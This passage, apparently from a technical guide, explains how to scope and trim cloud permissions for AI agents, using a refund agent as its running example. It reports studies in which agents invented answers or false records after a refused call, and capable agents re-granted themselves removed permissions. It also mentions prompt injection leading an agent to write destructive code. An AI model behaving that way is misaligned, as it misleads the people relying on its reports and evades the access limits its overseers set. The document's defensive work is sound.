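A single weight is too crude for a real decision because permission to delete the orders table counts the same as permission to check one item in it. The shop could instead give each permission its own weight.

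## Can an agent's needs be worked out from its code or its task?

The refund agent's code contains a call that reverses a mistaken refund, although the agent has not made that call in 90 days. A program that reads the code can find the call and keep the permission, which access analysis would flag as unused. Another approach works out the permissions from the task when someone assigns it to the agent. Neither approach needs a usage record, so a team can use both before an agent first runs.

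### Reading the code

In November 2025 AWS (2025) released IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool that writes a policy from an application's source code. Developers can run it themselves or let a coding assistant call it through MCP. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, describe how it works:

1. The tool searches the code for calls to AWS's software development kits, the libraries through which programs use AWS. About 9% of operation names belong to more than one service, so it also checks details such as the arguments. A Python call to `put_object` with a `Bucket` argument must be for S3, because the media service with an operation of the same name expects a `Path`.
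2. It looks up the permissions for each call in AWS's reference data, then adds any that AWS services require when they call each other on the program's behalf. Saving a file to an encrypted S3 bucket, for example, can also require `kms:GenerateDataKey`, even if the code never mentions encryption. The lookup repeats until it finds no further dependencies.
3. It merges compatible rules into a policy and records which line of code led to each permission.

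This method suits the refund agent because its tools are fixed. The policy would include the three rare permissions, `GetObject`, `StartExecution` and `InvokeFunction`, because the code that uses them exists whether or not it has run. It would leave out `DeleteTable`, as long as the shop excluded its old set-up scripts from the analysis. If a developer deleted a tool and ran Autopilot again, the new policy would drop any permission that no other tool used.

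Autopilot is weakest at identifying resources, because programs often read the name of a table or bucket from their settings. It writes a wildcard in place of the name. The refund agent's rule for the orders table would therefore cover every DynamoDB table in the region until someone filled in the name.

Filieri and colleagues, who work at AWS, tested Autopilot on ten small programs, each written in four languages. They found the minimum policy for each program by removing actions until it failed. Autopilot's policies were sufficient for nine of the ten programs. The tenth needed a permission missing from the tool's list of service dependencies, which AWS experts compile by hand. On average, Autopilot's policies had 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimum, depending on the language. The best combination of AWS's ready-made policies had 51 times as many.

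In a second test, Filieri and colleagues replaced the live policies of 12 components in a working chatbot, one at a time, and 11 components still worked. The other failed in 12 of 16 scenarios because it read a setting through a helper library, and Autopilot only recognises direct calls.

Autopilot's 12 policies contained 586 actions in total, compared with 937 in the developers' policies. The paper's abstract describes this as "about 60% fewer", but 586 is only 37% fewer than 937. Most of the difference comes from one component, which the developers granted 339 actions and Autopilot granted 70. Without that component, Autopilot's total is only 14% lower.

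AWS extended IAM Policy Autopilot to support Terraform plan files, which list the infrastructure a team is about to create (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). This could help with writing installation roles.

### Programs that the model writes

Filieri and colleagues left out the chatbot's component for Bedrock agents because they had not set up the AgentCore runtime it requires.

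An agent with only narrow tools such as `get_order` should be no harder to analyse than other software. A tool that runs programs the model writes is harder to analyse because its code only accepts a program as text and executes it. That program doesn't exist yet when Autopilot runs, so Autopilot can't find any AWS calls the program might make.

The resulting policy for that tool would be empty or nearly so. This is correct if the programs only do arithmetic, such as splitting a refund. The shop could then run them under a separate role with no access to its data. Such a policy is useless for a coding assistant that manages AWS from the command line.

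The shop could analyse each program just before running it, but this would show only which permissions the program requires. If a planted instruction led the model to write a program that deletes the orders table, a policy generated from that analysis would allow the deletion.

Autopilot's repair feature carries a similar risk. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot*, a coding assistant can use the tool to analyse an access-denied error and propose a policy change, which the developer approves. If the model made the refused request by mistake, the change would grant a permission the agent doesn't need.

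### Predicting permissions from the task

Task-based scoping uses the text of the request instead of the code. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- A role ceiling lists everything that agents in a given department may hold.
- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task requires.
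- Prohibition rules break up risky pairs, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, unless the department's written duties call for both.

The dataset had 600 tasks for six departments of an invented company. A language model labelled each task with the permissions it required, from a list of 15, and an independent expert's labels matched the model's almost perfectly. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the 15 weights added up to 31.

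The chosen classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers. Noyan compared it with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six worked examples:

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission | Average excess weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |
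| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |

For the full-system test, Noyan made the classifier stricter, which cut its average excess to 0.53. The baseline was an agent with all 15 permissions for every task. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of that weight, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the full system removed 84.4%.

The 84.4% is measured against a baseline that includes permissions the tasks needed, so the remaining 15.6% was not all excess. The classifier left 4.89 of the 31 points in place, and only 0.53 of those were excess, so a perfect system would have scored 86% at most. The figure also counts needed permissions that the system removed by mistake. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came entirely from two such mistakes.

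The system removed nearly all of the excess, but it also denied a needed permission in 23% of tasks. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. At 23%, a refund agent with 1,000 conversations a day would stall or need help in 230 of them. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for live use of fewer than 10% of tasks wrongly denied and an average precision of at least 0.90, but no version met it.

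The prohibition rules removed nothing that the first two checks had allowed. Noyan also tested them as a backup for a bypassed classifier. They cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A ceiling often contains both permissions in a risky pair when the task needs only one, and the rules removed one of them regardless of the task. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent runs, so that they block only an attempt to use the second permission in a pair.

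All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle a description that an attacker had altered. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) offers a partial defence for coding agents. Its system, CapScope, predicts which files and commands the task will need from the user's request, before the agent has read any of the project's files or received any tool output. It then limits the agent to those files and commands for the whole task.

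Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for any classifier, and if the owner hasn't written down what the agent may do, the classifier has to guess. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and recorded 143 actions outside what the user had authorised. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs. When the researchers wrote the rules out and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

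### Calculating permissions from a plan

MiniScope, a system from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, waits until the agent has drawn up a plan. The agent lists the tool calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that allows them. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total.

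Language models are less reliable at this calculation. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the same plans and lists of scopes, and the commercial ones found the best answer only 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to find six over-privileged connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32.

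The solver doesn't check whether the agent's plan uses more data than the task needs. If the refund agent planned to read every order to find one customer's, the solver would find the smallest permission that allows reading every order. MiniScope relies on the user to notice the problem and refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

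*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can also have several minimal permission sets, with no obvious way to choose between them. The refund agent might find a lost order through either the customer list or the email archive. A solver can count the operations each route allows, but the shop has to decide which data it would rather expose.

### Charging for unused authority

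Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, lets permissions change during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowed permissions use up a budget for as long as the agent holds them, at a rate of

s × Σ h · w

per minute. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. With one of those three, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3. The system refuses the third however much budget remains.

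Before choosing a tool, the agent receives these prices and the running cost of any permission it holds but isn't using. It can return a permission at any time to stop the charge. If the budget runs out, the system takes back everything the agent has borrowed.

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a coding assistant repairs a failing build. It borrows read access to the code for 6 minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for another 6 minutes, which raises the rate to 14. It returns both permissions when it finishes, and the total is 93 units. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have come to 240 units.

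These numbers come from a simulation with invented settings and no real agent. The later trial of privilege labels suggests that prices alone may not be enough, since on several models the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. An enforced budget might work better because an agent that wasted it would have to stop working, but Parkinson and colleagues leave that test for future research.

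A budget also limits how long an agent holds data, but this matters little if copying takes seconds. In the same simulation, a hijacked assistant held eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and only the forbidden combination stopped it from publishing them.

### How the methods compare

| | Usage records | Code analysis | Task-based scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information required | Weeks or months of activity | Source code and a catalogue of permissions | The request or plan, and the owner's rules |
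| Needed permissions it misses | Those for rare events | Those behind helper libraries, unlisted dependencies or model-written programs | Those the request doesn't suggest |
| Excess permissions it keeps | Any the agent used needlessly | Unused code paths and wildcard resources | Wrong predictions and wasteful plans |
| Works before first deployment? | No | Yes, for fixed code | Yes, but a trained classifier needs labelled examples |

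Experiments can settle some of the doubtful cases. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the permissions that a project's instruction files request for coding agents. It removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. If both results pass the project's tests, that task didn't need the permission, though another task might.

### A broad role with narrow credentials

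A team can use one role for several tasks and narrow its permissions for each. On AWS, a trusted program can take on the agent's role and attach a session policy to the temporary credentials it receives. The credentials then normally allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. For a conversation about a delivery date, they might allow only `GetItem` on the orders table, while for one about a refund they might also allow updating the order and queuing the payment. GitHub has a similar option. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub app can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories.

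The program that issues the narrow credentials has to run outside the agent, and the broad role can't be the agent's own execution role. Otherwise, a program the model writes could fetch the broad credentials and use those instead.

Usage analysis still matters in this arrangement because the role limits what a mistaken or manipulated classifier can grant. If the shop has removed `DeleteTable` from the role, no session policy can restore it. Parkinson and colleagues would also use the records to adjust the baseline. The system would propose adding a permission that an agent has borrowed in most of its recent tasks, or removing a baseline permission that has gone unused, and the owner would decide whether to make the change.

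Combining usage records with code analysis works better than either alone. Suppose the refund agent's fixed tools cover its whole job, and the needless scan came from a program that the model wrote. The 24 permissions then divide like this:

| | Used in 90 days | Not used in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| **In the tools' code** | 8 for daily work | 3 for rare events |
| **Not in the tools' code** | `Scan` | 12 leftovers |

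The top row is exactly what the agent needs. A real case would be less clear-cut, because Autopilot includes some actions that a program doesn't need and misses calls made through helper libraries. But a permission that appears in neither the code nor the records is much safer to remove than one that is merely unused.

AWS recommends starting with a policy from Autopilot and later using Access Analyzer to find unused permissions. If the shop did this without rechecking the code, it would remove the three rarely used permissions that Autopilot had correctly included.

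## How are unused permissions removed without breaking the agent?

Of the refund agent's 15 unused permissions, 12 are leftovers and three are for rare events. The shop has to remove the 12 from a role that the live agent uses every time it looks up an order. A careful team ranks the findings, asks the role's owner about them, checks a smaller policy, releases it in stages and keeps a quick way to undo the change. The shop should remove `DeleteTable`, which lets the agent delete the orders table, but keep `StartExecution`, which the agent needs to reverse mistaken refunds.

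### Which permissions to remove first

A permission is worth removing early if keeping it is likely to cost more than removing it by mistake. Let q be the chance of misuse within a year and D the damage it would do. Let p be the chance that the agent needs the permission in that year, and C the cost of the failed task, including the time it takes to restore access. The priority is then

q · D − p · C

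With invented figures for four of the shop's findings:

| Permission | q | D | p | C | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DeleteTable` | 1% | $200,000 | 1% | $500 | $1,995 |
| `DeleteItem` | 1% | $50,000 | 1% | $500 | $495 |
| `CreateQueue` | 1% | $100 | 1% | $500 | −$4 |
| `StartExecution` | 1% | $5,000 | 90% | $2,000 | −$1,750 |

Nobody can estimate q well, but the damage varies so much between permissions that the order is often clear. The shop can lower C somewhat by making access faster to restore, which makes more removals worthwhile.

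Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* prioritizes permissions that can create or destroy data, change identities or open a route for data to leave. Permissions that let a role widen its own access should probably be removed first, because an agent could use them to undo every other removal. *Permissions on the Loose* found unneeded permissions of this kind in 18.8% of 789 serverless applications. Read permissions can also be a high priority. IAMTrail rates AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy as high risk because it allows reading stored secrets.

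Permissions can also be removed in order of how long they have gone unused. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two AWS employees, one of whom leads the team that builds Access Analyzer, recommend starting with a 365-day window, clearing those findings, then shortening the window to 270 days and later 90. This puts the safest removals first, but the refund agent's role is less than a year old, so it would keep `DeleteTable` until the following June.

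### Asking the owner

AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* describes an administrator who finds that a developer has stopped using several services. She confirms that he has left the security team before removing the access he had for that job. She then looks up which policies grant access to the other unused services. Colleagues still use one of these services through the same group, so she leaves that permission in place. The refund shop also needs to check for other users if its stock agent shares a policy with the refund agent, because the stock agent uses `UpdateTable` every Friday.

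In another of AWS's scenarios, no one has tried to use a service in the past year. The administrator doesn't ask anyone about it, and AWS concludes that he can "safely remove" it. That is too confident, because a permission that an agent needs about once a year can easily go unused for a whole year.

The owner should be able to say what each permission was for, whether anyone plans to use it, and which events would require it. At the shop, asking the owner would prevent `StartExecution` from being removed. Sonrai Security notes that in large companies the owner may be a team that no longer exists. In that case, blocking the permission temporarily is safer than removing it permanently.

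### Proving that the new policy adds nothing

The shop's draft policy, whether Access Analyzer or a developer wrote it, needs checking before release. Let G′ be the permissions it grants. AWS's CheckNoNewAccess tests whether

G′ − G = ∅

or in words, whether the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the tool uses the same kind of logical solvers as external access analysis to look for a request that only the new policy would allow. It reads no access logs. Because the solvers reason about all possible requests, a pass gives strong assurance. When the tool can't decide, it fails the policy.

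This check catches edits that only look like reductions. Suppose a developer cuts the orders rule from 11 actions to four but changes the resource from `table/orders` to `table/*`. The rule now covers every table in the region, so the check fails. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives a similar example. The old policy lets people start and stop only the virtual machines tagged with their own names. The new one lists the same two actions but omits that condition.

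A pass doesn't show that the agent will still work, since a policy that denies everything also passes. Nor does it show that `DeleteTable` has gone, because an unchanged policy passes too. For that, the shop can use CheckAccessNotGranted, which fails if a policy allows any action on a given list. AWS's example list happens to contain `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, and the check finds it inside the wildcard `dynamodb:Delete*`. (The third check in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, CheckNoPublicAccess, is for resources' own policies.)

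The checks consider only the policies the customer submits. If a second policy on the role also allows table deletion, the first can pass even though the agent can still delete tables. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests approving policies automatically if they pass and inspecting the rest. This rule works for preventing excess access but is a poor one for removals, because a policy that breaks the agent can pass as easily as one that doesn't.

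### Replaying old requests

Google's Policy Simulator tests for lost access instead. As Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* explains, it collects the access attempts from the last 90 days and evaluates each one twice, under the current policy and under the proposed one. It then lists the attempts with different results. For a removal, the list is essentially

U − G′

which is the recorded use that the new policy would refuse. The shop really wants to know N − G′, the needed permissions that the new policy lacks.

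If a team removes only what the agent hasn't used in 90 days, the permissions the agent did use, U, all remain in G′. Replaying the same 90 days will therefore find no problem, even if the team has removed a permission like `StartExecution`. Replay is more useful for catching drafting mistakes, such as a replacement bundle that omits a permission the agent used last week.

The simulator also has practical limits:

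- It fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access logs for the period. If Google counts each attempt separately, that is only about 55 a day.
- It covers a few types of resource, including storage buckets, databases and virtual machines, but not AI Platform models. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*, it could not simulate the removal of eight permissions, including those to read and delete stored files.
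- It can't evaluate grants with conditions, so it reports those results as unknown.
- It misses some losses when one program issues narrowed credentials to another. If a team cuts the issuing program's permissions, the agent that receives the credentials loses access too, but the simulator doesn't report it.

Google can also replay 90 days of requests against a proposed deny rule. According to Google Cloud, that period can end up to 10 days before the test, so the newest activity may be missing.

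### Test runs for rare events

Neither check covers events that haven't happened, so the shop has to simulate them. In a separate test account with invented customers, it can pay a refund to the wrong person and ask the agent to reverse it, then test an old warranty claim and a delivery dispute in the same way. The agent should run under a copy of the role with the smaller policy, because tests under the live role would make its unused permissions look used.

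One successful test run is not enough, because the model may choose a different route next time. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The shop should also run the tests under the old policy, or it may blame the removal for ordinary variation. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks and found that two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

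### A block that is easy to lift

The shop doesn't have to edit the role's main policy straight away. It can attach a second policy with a rule like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "dynamodb:CreateTable",
    "dynamodb:UpdateTable",
    "dynamodb:DeleteTable"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

A deny overrides any allow, so a second policy that denies these permissions takes them away from the agent while the original policy stays intact. To restore them, the shop detaches the second policy. Unlike removing the permissions from the original policy, the deny also blocks access that a resource's own policy grants to the role.

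Sonrai Security prefers to put these denies in organisation-wide policies, where a security team can block a permission across many accounts. In one AWS scenario, an administrator consults the teams, then blocks two services that a group of test accounts hasn't used in 180 days. A central deny can affect everyone in the accounts it covers, so it may need exceptions. Access Analyzer doesn't account for organisation-wide policies, so it will keep listing the blocked permissions as unused.

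The shop can try the deny on a small share of its work first. Suppose a copy of the agent under the restricted role handles 5% of conversations for 14 days. If the agent normally uses a permission r times a day, the chance that the trial includes at least one use is

1 − exp(−0.05 × 14 × r) = 1 − exp(−0.7r)

A small trial has a 99.9% chance of revealing that the agent still needs a permission it uses 10 times a day, but only a 0.8% chance for one it uses every 90 days on average. The trial therefore guards against mistakenly removing everyday permissions, while protection for rarely used ones depends on the test runs and on quick restoration.

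Once the deny has been in force for longer than the longest gap between scheduled jobs, the shop can delete the permissions from the main policy and remove the deny. If the main policy is a customer managed policy, which is stored separately from the role, AWS can save the edited text as a new version and keep the old one. The shop can then undo the change by making the old version the default again.

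The same approach works for a whole role, such as one left over from an abandoned pilot. Deleting the role is hard to reverse because someone would have to recreate its trust policy and repair every reference to it. Sonrai Security recommends quarantine, which blocks the role's permissions but keeps the role. On AWS, a rule that denies every action does this and also stops sessions already running, whereas changing the trust policy would only prevent new sessions.

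### What an agent does after a refusal

An ordinary program without a permission it needs tends to fail in the same way each time. An agent's code usually returns the refusal to the model, whose next output is hard to predict. Suppose the shop has blocked `StartExecution` by mistake and a refund has gone to the wrong customer:

| The model's next step | Refused calls in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
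| Repeats the call four times | 5 | The refund is not reversed |
| Reports that it can't reverse the refund | 1 | A member of staff can take over |
| States that the money is on its way back | 1 | Nobody knows that anything is wrong |
| Marks the order "refund reversed", which the role allows | 1 | The shop's records are now wrong too |

An alarm based on the number of errors would single out the first case, although the last two are worse.

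*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on multi-step tasks on a real file system, denying them access to something they needed. The agents failed honestly in 78.1% of these runs, made up an answer in 15.3% and got the right answer in 6.6%, although each task was designed with another way to reach the right answer. Instructing the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value cut the made-up answers to 6%.

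In a further test, Kaynar and colleagues let the agents change file permissions. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached only 4.2%. A capable agent with the right to edit IAM policies might restore any permissions the shop had removed, which is a good reason to remove that right first.

How a tool reports a refusal also matters. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that its tools failed to supply. Under the study's main prompt, none of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported a server error or a timeout, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value. The agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues did worse after explicit refusals, perhaps because their tasks took several steps and two of the four models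 were older Llama models.

The shop's tools should therefore pass AWS's refusal to the model as an error. If a tool catches the error and returns an empty list, the model could tell a customer that an old order never existed. Sethi and colleagues also required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, which cut dishonest answers across all failure types from 14.10% to 0.87%. A monitoring program can search for that statement.

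Agents don't always stop after a clear error. Kraishan found that after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that in its tests of long tasks, agents sometimes kept looking for tools to handle the output of a call that had failed. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets its operator choose what happens when a permission is missing. The agent can ask the user for the permission, suggest a workaround, or have a language model work out which permission is missing, with or without the user's approval. Using the last option without approval would defeat a trial removal, because it could restore the permission at the first refusal.

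The shop should judge a removal by comparing how many tasks of each kind the agent completes correctly before and after the change. It should check refunds against the payment company's records instead of relying on what the agent reports. For rare tasks, someone can read every conversation. They should also read the conversation that led to a refused call before restoring the permission, because a refused `DeleteTable` may mean that the removal stopped an attack.

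### Netflix's automatic removal

Netflix was removing unused permissions automatically by 2018. In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), one of the system's developers describes how it worked. Netflix gave each new application its own role with a default set of mostly harmless permissions. After a set period, a program called Repokid rewrote the role's policy without the permissions the application hadn't used. Developers who wanted a permission back needed only a short conversation with the security team, since Repokid would remove it again if they didn't use it.

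Netflix's *Repokid* documentation lists several safeguards. By default, the program skips roles less than 90 days old and waits seven days between scheduling a removal and allowing it. Administrators can exempt roles known to need certain permissions only occasionally. Repokid also stores each version of a policy it finds, so one command can restore an earlier one. Netflix was working on ways to notify developers and let them delay or block a change.

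McPeak wrote in a summary of a 2018 talk that this happened "without manual effort from developers or the security team". But in the interview, McPeak said that applications with infrequent needs went to manual review, though there were relatively few of them. McPeak also argued that the method eventually produces perfect least-privilege policies because the application uses every permission that remains. That assumes the application needs every permission it uses, which is a poor assumption for an agent that sometimes reads a whole table to find one order.

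Repokid's automated removal would work badly on the refund agent's role because the usage records are too coarse. According to its documentation, Repokid removes access only to whole services that a role hasn't used, so it would remove `StartExecution` and `InvokeFunction`, which the agent needs, and keep all 12 leftover permissions.

An automatic removal tool also needs powerful permissions of its own. Repokid's documented setup lets it delete roles and rewrite the policies of any role in an account, so an attacker who took it over could use it to grant new permissions.

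### Should removal be automatic?

Sonrai Security argues that most companies never act on their findings about unused permissions, because new identities appear faster than staff can review them, each removal may involve three teams, and a mistake can stop production. Sonrai sells a product that blocks unused permissions centrally and restores them through an approval in a chat program. Sonrai gives no figures for how many findings go unresolved. Its claim that AWS customers have no fast way to restore access is overstated, since they can restore an earlier policy version or detach a deny policy.

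AWS agrees that automation alone "produces findings no one acts on", but its remedy is regular human review. It recommends working through the findings each week in order of severity, and reviewing high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones. Reviewers can find out whether a permission is needed for upcoming work, which usage records don't show. Regular review depends on having enough reviewers, and AWS offers no evidence that weekly reviews keep up in large companies.

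The Netflix approach relied on noticing breakages quickly. McPeak said Netflix detected broken applications and could repair them at the push of a button, but did not say how many broke. Broken agents are just as easy to repair but harder to detect, because an agent can finish a conversation politely without having done the job.

That favours automatic blocking for permissions that could do great damage and appear in neither the agent's code nor its usage records. Automatically blocking `DeleteTable` would not disrupt the agent's work, but if the rule blocked `StartExecution`, the shop might not find out until a customer asked about missing money.

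## How is it checked that the role stays small?

Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's 12 leftover permissions and keeps the three for rare events. The role then allows 12 actions: the 11 that the agent needs, and `Scan`. If someone asks next year whether the role is still that small, the answer rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | When the evidence goes out of date |
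|---|---|---|
| The removal took effect | The role's access, worked out again from every policy that applies | At the next change to any of those policies |
| No removed permission has returned | A complete history of changes since the removal | When the history has a gap |
| The remaining permissions still match the job | The owner's account of the job, compared with everything the role allows | When the job or the agent changes |

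The shop could prove that it removed `DeleteTable` in December even though a deployment restored it in January. A role that nobody has changed since December could also be too broad by March, because the shop has given delivery disputes to another agent.

### Confirming the removal

A closed finding doesn't prove that a permission was removed. AWS also closes the finding when the agent uses the permission or tries to.

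After the change, the shop should read the role's policies back from AWS rather than rely on the file it meant to deploy, since a developer may have applied that file to the test copy of the role by mistake. The shop can then run internal access analysis on the orders table, which covers the policies that unused-access analysis ignores. The results should no longer list the refund agent among the identities that can delete the table.

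The most direct test is to try the deletion, but this would destroy the table if the role still has the permission. Trying it on a different table wouldn't show whether the permission was removed, because the role never covered any other table. A trial in the test account is safe and shows that the smaller policy works as intended, but the shop still has to confirm that the live role has the same policy.

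### Catching a permission that comes back

A removed permission can return without anyone deciding to restore it. If a developer removes `DeleteTable` from the policy in the AWS console but leaves it in the deployment file, the next deployment puts it back. A wildcard can also match actions that AWS later adds to a service, so the role can grow even if nobody at the shop edits anything.

Access analysis is slow to detect a removed permission that has been added back. If the permission returns on 1 March, the analysis can't report it as unused until 30 May, and may not report it at all if the agent uses it in the meantime.

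AWS therefore also recommends alerts. AWS Config, which tracks how resources are set up, detects changes to an agent's policies, role and permission boundary in near real time. EventBridge sends each rule violation to a notification service, which alerts the security team.

The one ready-made rule that AWS names, `iam-policy-no-statements-with-admin-access`, checks for full administrator rights, so a policy that restored only `DeleteTable` would pass. AWS tells teams to add custom rules for their agents. The shop's rule could list the 12 removed permissions and raise an alert if any policy on the role allows one of them. A second rule should check the policies on the table and the storage buckets, which can grant access without any change to the role.

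Someone also has to judge whether a change was expected. If the shop deploys ten times a day and every deployment triggers an alert, its staff will soon stop reading the alerts. The shop would do better to reserve alerts for changes that add access or bypass the normal deployment process.

### Boundaries and checks before deployment

An alert arrives after the permission is back, but a permission boundary can stop the permission from working at all. If P is what the role's own policies allow and B is what the boundary allows, those policies give the agent only

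P ∩ B

which is the set of permissions in both. The shop could set B to the 11 needed actions on their named resources, plus the plumbing for logs and model calls. An old deployment file could then put `DeleteTable` back into P, and AWS would still refuse the deletion. This boundary would also block `Scan`, which no usage record would ever have flagged.

AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, partly because an agent that can create or edit policies could otherwise raise its own privileges. The boundary is effective only if the ability to edit it is also restricted. If the deployment software can change both the role's policy and the boundary, one bad deployment file can remove the limits set by both.

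If the boundary only omits an action, a resource's own policy can still grant that action directly to the role's session. The shop can prevent this for the most dangerous permissions by explicitly denying them in the boundary. AWS also recommends organisation-wide policies for actions that no agent should ever perform.

If a large company writes one boundary for all its agents, that boundary has to allow every action that any of them needs. For the refund and stock agents, that is 17 actions, including six that the refund agent doesn't need. If someone added those six back to the refund agent's role, the boundary wouldn't block them.

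Before each deployment, the shop's release software can run CheckNoNewAccess on the proposed policy and hold any policy that would add access until a person approves it. The software should compare the proposal with the last approved policy, which the shop stores separately. If it used the live policy instead, the check would not flag a permission that someone had already added there by hand.

These controls slow legitimate changes, because a new tool may now require an edit to the policy, an edit to the boundary and an approval. A team that adds tools every week will feel pressure to loosen the boundary in advance. That would bring back the original problem, so approvals should be quick.

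### AWS's review schedule

AWS recommends several kinds of review, on different schedules:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Access Analyzer scans the agent roles in every account |
| After any policy change | Config detects the change and the security team gets an alert |
| Every week | Staff work through the findings, most severe first, and turn them into change requests |
| Every quarter | Staff look for permission drift and remove access that agents no longer require |
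| At intervals that depend on risk | Reviewers compare findings with logs, record what they did and sign off |

The quarterly review comes from AWS's guidance on least privilege, and the rest from its guidance on audits. AWS doesn't explain how the quarterly and risk-based reviews fit together or give a number of days for high-risk or low-risk agents. The simplest reading is that every agent should be reviewed at least once a quarter, with more frequent formal reviews for high-risk agents. AWS counts an agent as high-risk if it has broad permissions, can write to production data or has tools that change things. The refund agent meets that description, so a monthly review would be reasonable.

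Weekly sessions keep findings from piling up, but the shop learns little new from them about what the agent needs. With a 90-day window, two analyses a week apart share 83 days of activity, or 92% of their evidence. Two quarterly analyses share almost no activity, so the later one is a fresh check of the agent's needs.

Clearing findings weekly also corrects mistakes sooner. If someone adds a permission that the agent never uses, the finding appears after 90 days, and staff who clear findings each week will reach it by day 97. If they look only once a quarter, the permission could remain for about 181 days.

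Formal reviews address questions that the software can't answer. AWS's examples include whether a recent policy change was expected and whether the agent's privileges still suit its place in the business. Reviewers need the full list of permissions, because the findings cover only the unused ones. The refund agent uses `Scan`, so the findings would omit it, but a reviewer reading the role's 12 actions could ask why the agent reads the entire orders table.

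AWS's five-level maturity scale for managing agent permissions puts boundaries and change alerts at level 4, and reviews with documented sign-off at level 5. A small shop doesn't have to follow that order, since it can write a boundary for one agent in an afternoon and complete a signed review of 12 permissions in less time. Level 5 also uses unused-access findings to trigger automated fixes, which would leave the refund agent worse off if the automation removed `StartExecution`.

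### Changes that restart the observation

A review has to cover changes to the agent as well as to the role. AWS says agents' permissions drift faster than people's because of new tools, prompts and orchestration patterns (the ways agents pass work to one another). A new model or data source can also cause drift.

| Change | Why the old record may mislead | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may choose different tools for the same tasks | Repeat the tests for rare events and start a new usage record |
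| New prompt or tool descriptions | They can change the model's choices as much as a new model does | The same |
| New or retired tool | A new tool has no record, and a retired one leaves permissions behind | Analyse the code again and remove what no remaining tool needs |
| New data source | It may contain sensitive data or text from strangers, so familiar permissions become more dangerous | Review risky pairs, such as reading customer data and sending email |
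| New orchestration | Work moves to another agent, but its permissions stay where they were | Compare both roles with their new jobs |

AWS's last-accessed records don't show when the shop changed the agent, so the shop has to record those dates itself. Suppose it changes the agent's model on 1 February and runs a 90-day analysis on 1 March. The analysis goes back to 1 December, and the agent used the old model for the first 62 of those 90 days. If only the old model used a permission, on 10 January, the analysis won't list that permission as unused until April.

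If the shop gives the new version its own role to keep the records separate, that role should start with the reduced permissions, because changing the model doesn't justify restoring the right to delete tables.

### Measures of privilege over time

A company with hundreds of agents needs some numbers to follow. Let n(X) be the number of permissions in a set X. Four measures are useful:

- **Unused share:** n(G − U) / n(G)
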